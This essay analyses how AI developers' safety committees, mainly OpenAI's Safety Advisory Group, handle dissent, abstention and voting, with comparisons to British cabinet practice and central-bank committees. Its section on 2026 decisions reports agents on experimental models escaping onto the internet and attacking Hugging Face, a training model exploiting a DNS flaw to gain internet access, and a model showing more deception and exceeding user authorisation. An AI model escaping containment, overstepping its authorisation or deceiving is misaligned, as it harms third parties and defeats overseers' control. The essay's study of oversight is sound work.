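# Dissent, abstention and resignation in the internal safety committees of AI developers

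## The safety committees of AI developers and their rules on disagreement

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies for judging whether a model is too dangerous to train further, use inside the company or release. In a typical policy, the company lists capabilities it considers dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises tests and protective measures before it releases a model with those capabilities. At some developers, a safety committee helps review the test results and judge whether the protection is good enough. A safety committee is a standing group within the company or its board of directors that reviews the risks of models and advises or decides on them.

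Members of such a committee can read the same evidence and disagree because it is open to interpretation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the gravest risks, staff treat any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The decision on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

Suppose a developer has a safety committee of seven. A new model can find and exploit weaknesses in software well enough to count as dangerous. The company has trained it to refuse harmful requests, built monitors to catch users who get round the refusals, and written a report arguing that these safeguards are enough. Four members, including the chair, accept the report and want to release the model. The other three think that the testers had too little time and that nobody knows how often the monitors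 miss an attack. All seven agree on what the tests found but disagree about how much evidence a release requires.

### What decides whether the three can change anything

What dissenters can achieve depends mostly on whether the committee decides or advises. In a committee that decides, the vote is final unless a higher body reverses it. If members are split four to three in favor of releasing a model, the minority can stop the release by changing one mind, and the obvious person to persuade is the least certain of the four. An advisory committee only makes a recommendation, which someone else may reject, so persuading a colleague changes the advice but perhaps not the decision. The minority can also prevail without persuading any colleague, if the executive who receives the advice finds its reasons better than the majority's. For this to happen, the executive must learn that only four of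 the seven members recommended release and why the other three disagreed.

It also matters whether the members are employees or outside directors. Employees know the model, can question the people who ran the tests and notice when a report glosses over something, but they work for the executives whose plans they are judging. Outside directors earn their living elsewhere and sit on a body with authority over the chief executive. But they mostly see what management shows them, and few could rerun a test or spot a weak one without help.

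A chief executive who appoints the committee can choose people likely to agree and can decline to reappoint a member who dissents, without having to announce a reason. Members chosen by trustees, shareholders or a board do not face that pressure from management, though they may face other pressures from whoever chose them.

These features need not go together. A committee of outside directors may be purely advisory, and a committee of employees may make the final decision on some narrow technical question. OpenAI's internal committee is near one end of the range on all three features.

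### One release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's committee is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which the company describes as an internal group of its leaders from different functions. The SAG oversees the Preparedness Framework, whose current published version dates from 15 April 2025. The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

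The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, even if only staff will use them, and to some changes in existing models. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision.

Staff then run a set of automated tests. Each test has a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold, and the results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The two thresholds are "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it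 can ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower and more expensive evidence such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies.

If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out how the harm could come about, which safeguards address each route, how well they work, what risk remains and what the report's own limits are. The disagreement among the seven arises at this stage. Under OpenAI's rules, the SAG can conclude with confidence that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk and recommend release, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend more safeguards or different conditions of release.

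For a divided committee the middle finding is the natural compromise, since it turns a disagreement about sufficiency into a request for evidence. The three could also press for the opinion of independent experts, which the SAG may seek. Under the framework, however, the SAG is to "strive" to make any further actions it recommends as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. A member who wants a long delay therefore has to argue against that instruction as well as against the four.

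Appendix B of the framework, which covers decision-making, contains no voting rule for the group's findings. Instead, the chair of the SAG makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG". This could mean that the chair decides only when the members fail to agree, or that the chair decides every conclusion and the other members act as advisers. OpenAI does not say which it means. On either reading, the majority view does not bind the chair. If the chair in the example sided with the three, the group could submit a finding of "insufficient" although four of its seven members disagreed.

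The finding then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to release. It considers the SAG's recommendation but is not bound by it. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, so OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by prolonging the debate. If the three refused to attend, or refused to sign anything until they had another month of tests, the chief executive could release the model anyway. Under the same clause, leadership can stop a training run without first asking the SAG.

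The board sits above the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions, but Appendix B does not give it the power to reverse them. The SSC can also require reports and information from leadership, the party whose decision is under review. Appendix B provides no channel for an outvoted member of the SAG to put a case to the directors.

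The same leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says the short terms balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives", and it expects the chair to rotate too. The terms also mean that leadership decides each year whether to reappoint members who may have opposed its plans.

On some earlier questions, the wording gives the SAG more than a power to advise.

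| Question | What the SAG does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this model, where that is unclear? | Makes the final determination | The SAG |
| Which routes to severe harm should the company plan for? | Reviews and approves the threat models | The SAG, on the wording of the framework |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Determines this and recommends what follows | Leadership, on what follows |
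| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Assesses them and recommends | Leadership |
| Should the company release the model? | Recommends | Leadership, unless the board reverses it |
| Should the framework itself change? | Reviews the proposal and recommends | Leadership |

A member with doubts therefore has more leverage early in the process than late. The group's own judgement carries the most weight when it is considering an objection to the threat model, or a demand for a deep dive while the tests are still running. When the seven later debate whether to release, they can only give advice.

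### Whether the April 2025 text still applies

OpenAI wrote Appendix B, which refers only to "the Board", before it changed its corporate form in the recapitalisation of October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office said that it had won concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI's 2026 documents place the SSC on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

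OpenAI also published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) stated in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document refers readers to Appendix B for detail on how the company governs releases, so it leaves the roles of the SAG, leadership and the board unchanged.

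For Europe, the document adds oversight of these risks by the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models there. It also sets a much lower threshold for serious risk: a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model without further measures that sufficiently reduce it. When OpenAI accepts the risk, it records its reasons, drawing on the SAG's recommendations, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. The three doubters could reasonably ask for their worry about the monitors to be listed among those conditions, but the document doesn't entitle them to this.

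On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes much of the new practice. Models now need a safety review before internal use and another before release, and the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given purpose. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of Appendix B with these changes, so the April 2025 text still seems to be the published rule on who decides.

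OpenAI writes in the November post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Appendix B is firmer, since it makes the SAG responsible for reviewing the reports on each deployment within its scope. The softer wording may only reflect the wider subject of the post, which covers early research runs that the older rules did not always cover. It may also mean that the SAG now sees only some decisions, which would matter because members cannot dissent from decisions they were never shown. Only a revised Appendix B would settle the question.

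### Anthropic's route, and the other developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy under which experts inside the company draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, approve the report. The company informs its board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that oversees Anthropic alongside the board.

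At Anthropic, two named officers, rather than a committee of seven, have the power to approve the report, so there is no majority to count. The people most likely to share the view of the three doubters are among the experts who draft and comment on the report. They can express that view in the text, including the internal feedback that Anthropic attaches to it. If the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) did not approve, the report would lack one of its two approvals, so one doubter in that post appears to have more weight than three on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

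Anthropic's approval process changes when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a release adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must then both approve. The marginal-risk argument is awkward for any safety committee because every developer can make it about every other, so Anthropic does not leave the decision to management alone.

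OpenAI allows for a similar argument. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions do not change who decides, so if the four in the example had argued that a rival's model can already do everything theirs can, the matter would stay with OpenAI's chief executive, subject to reversal by the board, whereas at Anthropic it would go up to directors and trustees.

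Developers borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed its criteria for which risks to track. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and compares developers' policies, lists accountability as a shared feature in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The term refers to an intention to set up oversight both inside and outside the company, which is broad enough to cover both a committee with a veto and one that only writes memoranda. METR also cautions that each policy takes its own approach to managing risk, so Appendix B cannot be used as a guide to the internal bodies of Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta.

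### What OpenAI's rules leave out

Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks sets out how a member of the SAG should disagree. They set no quorum or majority and do not mention votes within the group, so abstention (taking part in a meeting without voting yes or no) has no defined effect. They also have no rule on recusal, in which a member withdraws from a matter altogether, usually because of a conflict of interest. This gap is surprising because the group is made up of company leaders, some of whom may have worked on the model under review. The frameworks do not give a minority the right to attach its reasons to the recommendation, and they do not require anyone to tell leadership or the board that the group was split. They also do not cover what happens if a member resigns in protest, or whether members must publicly defend a decision they opposed in private.

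OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the group's "decision and reasoning". The phrase implies one decision and one line of reasoning, so the record could include or omit the objections of dissenting members and still follow the rule. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They could thus find out that leadership had gone against the group's advice, but not necessarily that the group had been divided.

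Any OpenAI employee can also use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations of the framework or worries about how the company is carrying it out. The policy is an imperfect fit for the three, who object that the chair reached the wrong conclusion. The tests took place and the reports exist, and the three do not claim that anybody broke a rule. The wording is loose enough for them to call their objection a worry about implementation, but the investigation and corrective action that OpenAI promises are remedies for noncompliance.

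The SAG arguably has little need for voting rules, because it only advises the chief executive, who can ask each member directly. A small group of colleagues may also speak more freely when nobody is counting votes. This defence depends on the chief executive actually asking. If the executive receives only a single recommendation from a chair whom the executive appointed, the lack of a rule favours whoever drafts that recommendation.

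### Who took the decisions of 2026

OpenAI held back its own models several times in the second half of 2026, so that period is the best available test of how much of the published procedure is visible in practice.

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November.

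In a separate matter, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the Critical level in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, cites internal evaluations and expert assessments that "led us to conclude" this. Under the framework, the SAG reviews test results and determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, so "us" plausibly included the SAG, but the announcement's account of how the company reached its conclusion does not confirm this.

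On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in a post that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety concerns. The post is attributed to "OpenAI" and written throughout as "we". It does not name the person or committee that made the decision or mention a vote. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new security requirements. She was explaining the policy, and the article does not identify her as the person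 who chose it.

Fortune reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold, and the framework's text supports this. For Critical cyber capability, it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On that reading, a committee had little to decide once a model reached the threshold.

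But the halt was partial. Smaller training runs continued, as did Astra workloads that already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of others stayed paused. Seven informed people could split four to three over whether requirements drawn up over a few weeks amount to having "specified" a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when the question arose in August 2026, so it had to apply the old text.

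The August post contains one clear rule for cases of doubt, though it concerns monitoring and not committees. When the monitoring system raises its highest alarm, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Appendix B has no similar default for releases. If it did, a split among the seven over the safeguards would hold the model back until the four in favour of release persuaded the three against. Currently, the three have to persuade the chair or the chief executive to stop the release.

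A second halt followed in September. On the 20th, a model in training exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS (the internet's system for looking up addresses) and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 based on the company's November post. The report also describes a "Control Room" system that can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop. The report does not identify who ordered the September halt.

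The decision that most resembles the example came on 28 September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Colleagues can disagree about a trade-off, and "didn't quite" suggests a close call. The company has not made public whether the SAG recommended against release, whether it was unanimous, or whether leadership followed its advice or went further on its own.

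In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that a private company made it without any government having a say, not that one executive acted alone. He thinks OpenAI made the right choice but objects that nobody should have to rely on it to do so, given the money at stake and competitors who may choose differently. His argument would hold even if the SAG had voted seven to nothing. It also bears on the role of internal committees, because if no outside body can stop a release, it matters much more who inside the company can object and whether anybody has to listen to them.

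These accounts of the August pause, the September halt and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra mention no vote, count or named objection. The published procedure may have worked exactly as written each time, or the chief executive may have decided alone, as Appendix B permits, and told the SAG afterwards. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. No court has yet tested these allegations. The California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, even investigators with subpoena power have not yet seen what OpenAI's safety advisers recommended.

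## The duty to support a majority decision

OpenAI's August announcement about pausing training does not show whether everyone involved agreed or whether some people disagreed and kept quiet. Many institutions expect outvoted members to keep quiet, and some also expect them to defend the decision in public. This expectation is usually called collective responsibility, which is confusing because the phrase also means that all members of a body answer for what the body did. The Institute for Government's *Collective responsibility*, an explainer from a British think tank, opens with a definition about accountability for the government's actions as a whole. Most of the text, however, covers the rule that ministers keep their discussions private and then vote with the government or resign.

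The duty of support requires members to defend a decision, or at least not publicly oppose it, once the body has taken it. Shared blame is the responsibility members may bear for that decision afterwards. A member who breaks the duty of support by speaking out against a release may still share the blame for it.

### The British cabinet's rules

The best-documented duty of support is that of the British cabinet, the group of senior ministers who decide government policy under the prime minister. The duty is not created by statute, and its current wording is in the UK government's *Ministerial Code*, guidance that the prime minister issues and enforces, last updated in October 2025. Ministers may argue freely in private but are expected to keep a united front afterwards. They may not disclose one another's views or reveal which committee took a decision. The decision binds every member of the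 government, including those who argued against it.

According to Gay and Powell's *The collective responsibility of Ministers* (2004), a research paper for the House of Commons Library, a minister may not vote or speak against government policy. The convention also calls for positive support, so ministers who abstain without authorisation should normally lose their jobs, just as they would for a hostile vote. Under a similar rule in the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministerial Code* (2025), Scottish ministers must "defend" collective decisions "as necessary".

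In practice, a minister can sometimes avoid promoting a policy without opposing it. Nigel Lawson, the finance minister in 1988, disliked the new local tax that became known as the poll tax. He declined to put his name to the bill and could not bring himself to speak in its favour, but he did not attack it in public. He kept his post, so a sufficiently powerful minister could stay silent even though the strict rule required him to argue for the policy.

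Prime ministers have disagreed about whether the duty binds people who had no part in the discussion. In the nineteenth century, William Gladstone thought ministers were bound only if they had taken part in the cabinet's discussion. In the 1970s, Harold Wilson replied that nobody would accept this any more. His view prevailed, and ministers are bound even by the decisions of committees they never sat on. A modern government is probably too large to follow Gladstone's rule, but a safety committee of seven is small enough to do so.

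The run-up to the Iraq war is a good argument for Gladstone's version of the rule. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the use of intelligence before the war and found that the cabinet had discussed Iraq 24 times in the preceding year. But it never discussed the papers that officials had written, while a small group of ministers, officials and officers met separately some 25 times. Clare Short, who resigned from the cabinet in May 2003, complained that there was no real collective responsibility "because there is no collective". At OpenAI, the chief executive may decide on a release without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If the three doubters never saw the final safeguards report, only Wilson's version of the rule would oblige them to support the decision.

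### When prime ministers suspend the duty

British prime ministers have several times lifted the duty in advance through an "agreement to differ". In 1932, four ministers in a coalition government were ready to resign over a general tariff. Ramsay MacDonald persuaded them to stay by letting them speak and vote against it, though they resigned within eight months over a related trade policy.

In 1975 Wilson's government recommended that Britain stay in the European Economic Community and put the question to a referendum. Ministers who disagreed could campaign for the other side but had to follow the government's line in Parliament. Eric Heffer, a junior minister, spoke against the policy in the House of Commons two days after Wilson published these guidelines, and Wilson dismissed him at once. Tony Benn was more careful. He answered parliamentary questions by quoting "the views of the Government",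 which made clear that his own were different. Wilson had also asked ministers not to confront one another directly, but Benn and Roy Jenkins had what Wilson called a "public brawl" on television, according to the Institute for Government.

David Cameron followed much the same plan before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Haddon notes in *Collective cabinet responsibility and the EU referendum* that Cameron, unlike Wilson, also let ministers dissent in Parliament. The exception covered only the question of staying or leaving, not other European business. Dissenting ministers also lost the help of their officials and, as Civil Service World's *David Cameron* reported, had to rely on their political advisers and could not use departmental resources. A safety adviser allowed to dissent in public could be in a similar position, because the company owns the test results that the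 adviser's argument would rest on.

A duty that a prime minister can lift whenever it becomes inconvenient is hard to see as a general principle of loyalty. James Callaghan, Wilson's successor, told Parliament that the doctrine should apply "except in cases where I announce that it does not". The constitutional scholar Geoffrey Marshall, whose view LSE (2019) summarises, described the convention as an entitlement to the cabinet's solidarity that the prime minister can invoke or suspend. Haddon thinks the convention has lasted because it helps in managing a party and keeping a government coherent.

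Prime ministers have used it in ways that fit this reading. Voters were going to decide both referendums, so ministers could argue in public without leaving the country with no policy. In 1975 Wilson kept the rule in force in the Commons, where a government that loses enough votes falls. Enforcement also varies with the prime minister's strength. Short stayed in the cabinet for two months after saying on the radio that the government's Iraq policy was reckless. In March 2019 eight cabinet ministers voted against a government motion to seek a delay to Britain's departure from the EU, and Theresa May's weak government did not punish them. The Conversation's *Theresa May was right to reimpose collective ministerial responsibility* traces a steady weakening of the convention from Cameron's suspension onwards. Exceptions may therefore do lasting damage, although May's lack of authority alone could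 explain much of the indiscipline.

The strongest reason for requiring cabinet ministers to support majority decisions is that a divided government can lose a vote of confidence. AI developers don't face that risk, since no parliament can remove OpenAI's leadership over a split in its Safety Advisory Group. Northern Ireland's government has no such duty, partly because unionist and nationalist parties have to govern together whether or not they agree. The duty makes most sense among people who chose to pursue a common programme. Safety advisers share an employer, but a company that picks them for their different expertise should expect them to disagree about evidence.

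### The weaker rule in business

Many companies prefer a rule called "disagree and commit". Tunguz, in *Disagree and commit*, explains that colleagues must voice their disagreement, even when doing so is uncomfortable, and must all work for a decision's success once it is made. MediaPost's *What We Get Wrong About 'Disagree And Commit'* notes that people have credited the phrase to both Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems and Andy Grove of Intel. In Stanford eCorner's *Agree and Commit, Disagree and Commit* (2006), the executive Greg Ballard argues that nothing is more corrosive in a company than a debate that continues after the decision. Amazon made the rule one of its leadership principles.

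Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave an example in his 2016 letter to shareholders. His team wanted to make an Amazon Studios production. Bezos doubted that it would be interesting enough and disliked the business terms, but he wrote back that he would disagree and commit, and that he hoped it would become the most watched thing Amazon had ever made. In a passage that PYMNTS quotes, he wrote that the decision would have taken much longer if the team had needed to convince him "rather than simply get my commitment".

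Bezos published his doubts in a letter to shareholders, which a cabinet minister could not have done. He had to give the team money and effort, but he did not have to pretend he liked the idea. The main difference between the two rules is that a prime minister wants ministers' votes and public support, while "disagree and commit" mostly requires people to do the work properly.

It was an easy case, though. Bezos was the most powerful person in the argument, so he gave way by choice and could have changed his mind, whereas the three doubters would be giving way to the people who appoint them. The stakes were also low, because a dull television series only costs money. Amazon's letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, recommends a light process for decisions that the company can reverse, and suggests deciding with about 70% of the information one would like. OpenAI could withdraw a model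 good at finding software weaknesses, but not undo the break-ins that had already happened. Bezos's argument for speed therefore applies better to choosing which test to run first than to releasing a model.

If the three did commit, they would help make the monitors work and would not drag out the remaining tests to get the delay they had failed to win in the meeting. They would not have to tell anyone that the monitors were good enough. They should also keep looking for signs that the majority was wrong, because people who distrust a monitor are likely to notice its failures first. Ballard's complaint about endless debate has less force here, and the committee ought to reopen the question if an attacker gets past the monitors.

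British civil servants have a formal version of the rule. Each government department has an accounting officer, a senior official who is personally responsible for its spending. If a minister plans spending that the officer considers improper, the officer objects in writing, and the minister must give a written instruction to go ahead. The officer obeys it and sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, so that a committee of Parliament can see who was responsible. The officer cooperates fully, and nobody has to pretend that the officer agreed. NASA also lets staff disagree with a decision but support it, as one of three permitted responses.

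### Blinder's three types of committee

How much agreement members must feign also depends on how the committee works. In *Monetary Policy by Committee*, Blinder (2005) sorts the central bank committees that set interest rates into three types. On an individualistic committee, members vote for the policy they prefer and the majority wins. His example is the Bank of England, where about a tenth of decisions were five to four. On a genuinely collegial committee, members argue in private, reach a compromise and then all treat it as their own, as he thought the European Central Bank's governing council did. On an autocratically collegial committee, the chair more or less dictates the consensus and the other members go along with it.

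Blinder's example of the autocratic type is the rate-setting committee of the US Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan, who chaired it for more than 18 years and never lost a vote. The committee formally decided by majority rule, so written rules can be a poor guide to how a committee behaves. Greenspan still had to pay some attention to his colleagues because they could in principle rebel, and he sometimes adjusted his proposals slightly to win over a wavering member.

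OpenAI's SAG is closest to the autocratic type, at least on paper. Its chair makes any final decisions needed for the group, a formal power that Greenspan lacked. The group then advises a chief executive who can reject its conclusion, much as a committee advised New Zealand's central bank governor, who set interest rates alone. Blinder mentions that the New Zealand committee recorded its votes and kept minutes, which the bank used internally but did not publish. An advisory committee can therefore tell its decision-maker exactly how it split without telling anyone else. The SAG's chair could have the group do the same, or could run it as a genuinely collegial committee.

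Anthropic's ordinary procedure fits none of Blinder's three types, since the two officers who approve its risk reports resemble individual decision-makers who each hold a veto. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Anthropic's board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are all large enough to have an outvoted minority, and each could work as any of the three types.

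Blinder also considers who should speak in public for each type of committee. An individualistic committee needs several voices because outsiders should know about its disagreements. A genuinely collegial one may need only one, since the chair can report a real consensus. When a dominant chair suppresses dissenting votes, however, remarks by other members may be the only way for outsiders to learn that the unanimity is false. By this reasoning, the case for silence is weakest on committees with a dominant chair, where members are under the most pressure to stay silent.

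### Arguments for the duty

The best argument for a duty of support is probably that it encourages candour. The Institute for Government observes that frequent leaks make ministers less willing to contribute honestly. Safety committees have even more to lose, because their most useful remarks may be tentative, such as an engineer's unproven suspicion that a monitor is faulty. She is more likely to mention it if nobody can quote her later.

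Outsiders also need one body to hold to account. If seven members explain a release in seven ways, customers and regulators cannot tell what the company has promised, and each member can blame the others. Blinder similarly argues that a central bank with a cacophony of voices may in effect have no voice at all. Lord Palmerston wrote as prime minister that a minister's public statement commits colleagues who let it pass, and that it may oblige those who disagree to answer in public.

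Committee members who expect to continue a dispute elsewhere have less reason to settle it in the meeting. Members of the majority may stop sharing their doubts if they fear the minority will repeat them to the press. The staff who build the safeguards also need to know that a decision won't change within a few days.

These are good arguments, but they don't justify the full cabinet rule, because none of them gives the three members who lost the vote a reason to tell the public that the safeguards are sufficient. Members can protect candour by keeping one another's remarks private, without praising the outcome. A committee could publish a count of four to three without attributing any remarks, although economists have found that publishing votes has effects of its own. The majority can supply the official explanation that accountability requires. The worry about endless campaigning is only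 a reason for the losers to stay quiet.

### Arguments against it

When members must publicly support a majority decision, outsiders lose the warning that open dissent would give them. Gay and Powell call the unanimity of ministers a constitutional fiction, and Malone (2016), in *Cabinet collective responsibility*, expected ministers to return to the "fiction of internal consensus" once the referendum was over. Such a fiction does little harm if outsiders recognize it. British voters know that ministers disagree. Investors know that members of the Federal Reserve's committee vote with the chair unless they disagree fundamentally, so nobody took the low number of dissenting votes between 2000 and 2005, only seven in 51 meetings, as proof of harmony.

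People outside an AI company mostly lack this knowledge. If OpenAI told a hospital that its safety advisers had reviewed a model, the hospital could reasonably assume that all of them were satisfied. The three doubters would then appear to certify monitors they do not trust. This is worse than a minister defending a tariff, because people expect politicians to defend their government. When a safety specialist defends a monitor, other specialists may treat that defense as technical evidence and check less themselves.

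On balance, it seems reasonable to ask outvoted members for confidentiality and full effort, and unreasonable to ask them to vouch for the decision. A duty of silence is harder to judge, but it does less harm if the directors know about the split and can act on it. If nobody above the chair has heard the objection, silence keeps the warning from everyone who could use it.

### Members who only advise

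British practice extends the duty to some people outside the government. Parliamentary private secretaries are members of Parliament who assist ministers. Under the ministerial code, they lose the post if they vote against the government, because it needs their votes in the Commons. A chief executive, by contrast, needs a safety adviser's judgement, which becomes less useful if the adviser has to adjust it to match her colleagues'.

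The history of the convention offers a better precedent for advisers. In the eighteenth century, British kings usually saw their ministers one at a time, which tended to keep the ministers divided. The ministers responded by agreeing beforehand to give the same advice. This gave them power over a king who could otherwise have picked whichever minister suited him. Safety advisers could do the same. If all seven wanted another month of tests and told the chief executive so in the same words, he could not simply listen to the most accommodating one.

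But the ministers chose that solidarity themselves and used it to constrain the person they advised. If a chief executive imposes it on a divided committee, it has the opposite effect, because nobody is left to contradict a recommendation that suits him. It also hides the experts' disagreement from him.

It is also unclear which decision the advisers would have to support. Suppose all seven advise against a release and the chief executive goes ahead. Supporting their committee's decision would mean opposing the company, while supporting the company's would mean defending a judgement they unanimously rejected and had no vote on. Ministers accept a comparable burden in return for a share of power, which advisers do not have. The accounting officer's position suits advisers better, because they can object in writing and then carry out the decision without endorsing it. The company can fairly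 expect them to be discreet with outsiders, but a duty to keep their disagreement from the chief executive or the directors would defeat the purpose of having advisers.

### Voting with the majority

The cabinet convention does not support a stricter rule that would require members to join the majority in the vote itself. Ministers must vote with the government in Parliament, but only after the cabinet has decided, and inside the cabinet they are free to argue for any position.

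The Federal Reserve came close to such a rule in February 1994. According to Blinder, the transcript of that meeting shows that a clear majority wanted to raise interest rates by half a percentage point. Greenspan insisted on a quarter of a point and a unanimous vote, and he got both. Anyone who saw only the result would have thought the whole committee preferred the smaller rise.

A rule that members vote with the majority also has a logical problem, because there is no majority until the votes are counted. Members have to guess what it will be or follow the chair. Suppose four of the seven members privately oppose a release, but each believes she is the only one. The committee would reject the release four to three if everyone voted honestly, but approve it seven to nothing if everyone voted with the majority they expected. A duty to support the decision afterwards cannot cause this mistake,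 because it begins only once the members know the real count.

Milder versions of this duty are easier to defend. The Federal Reserve's custom of dissenting only over fundamental disagreements avoids public disputes over small rate differences and makes each dissent more informative. It works reasonably well for interest rates because the committee can correct them at its next meeting, and the published minutes include some of the disagreement that doesn't appear in the votes. A committee deciding on a release may not be able to correct a mistake before it causes harm. If it adopted the custom, it would need to define "fundamental", and the definition should include doubts about whether the safeguards meet the company's own standard.

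A committee could also vote twice. It would first count its members' honest opinions and send the result, with the minority's reasons, to whoever decides. After the decision, it would vote on carrying it out. The three dissenters could vote yes in this second round without misleading anyone, because they would only be promising to do their part. The arrangement is honest only if anyone who sees the second count can also see the first, because if the company published the second count alone, seven promises to cooperate would look like expert endorsements.

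## Voting against, abstaining and the counting of votes

A committee needs a counting rule to turn its members' votes into a decision. Suppose a seven-member committee votes on releasing a model, and three members vote yes, two vote no and two abstain. Whether the release passes depends on how the committee's charter defines a majority.

### Three meanings of a majority

In one example, all seven members of a committee attend a vote on a release. Three vote for it, two vote against and two abstain. If release needs a majority of the votes cast, it passes with three of five. If it needs a majority of the members present, it fails, because three is less than half of seven. It also fails if it needs a majority of all members, since everyone is present. If the two undecided members stay at home instead of abstaining, release passes under the second rule, with three of the five members present,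 but still fails under the third.

| Release needs a majority of | Two members abstain in the room | The same two stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | Passes, 3 of 5 | Passes, 3 of 5 |
| Members present | Fails, 3 of 7 | Passes, 3 of 5 |
| All members | Fails, 3 of 7 | Fails, 3 of 7 |

When approval depends on the share of members present who vote in favour, two members who abstain to leave the choice to their colleagues can block a release that would have passed if they had left the room.

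Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) give the fullest list of options for AI companies in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They expect virtually all boards to decide by voting, with the majority calculated from either the total membership or the members present. A board could require a larger majority, such as 67% or unanimity, for certain types of decision. They mention more unusual options, such as giving outside experts a temporary vote or letting members show how strongly they feel, but expect most boards to keep to one person, one vote.

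The Oversight Board (2025), an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, calculates a majority from the members present and lets members abstain on ordinary business. An abstention therefore seems to have the same effect as a vote against. But the bylaws also define a majority by reference to the members "deciding on a particular matter", and a lawyer could argue that this excludes abstainers from the count.

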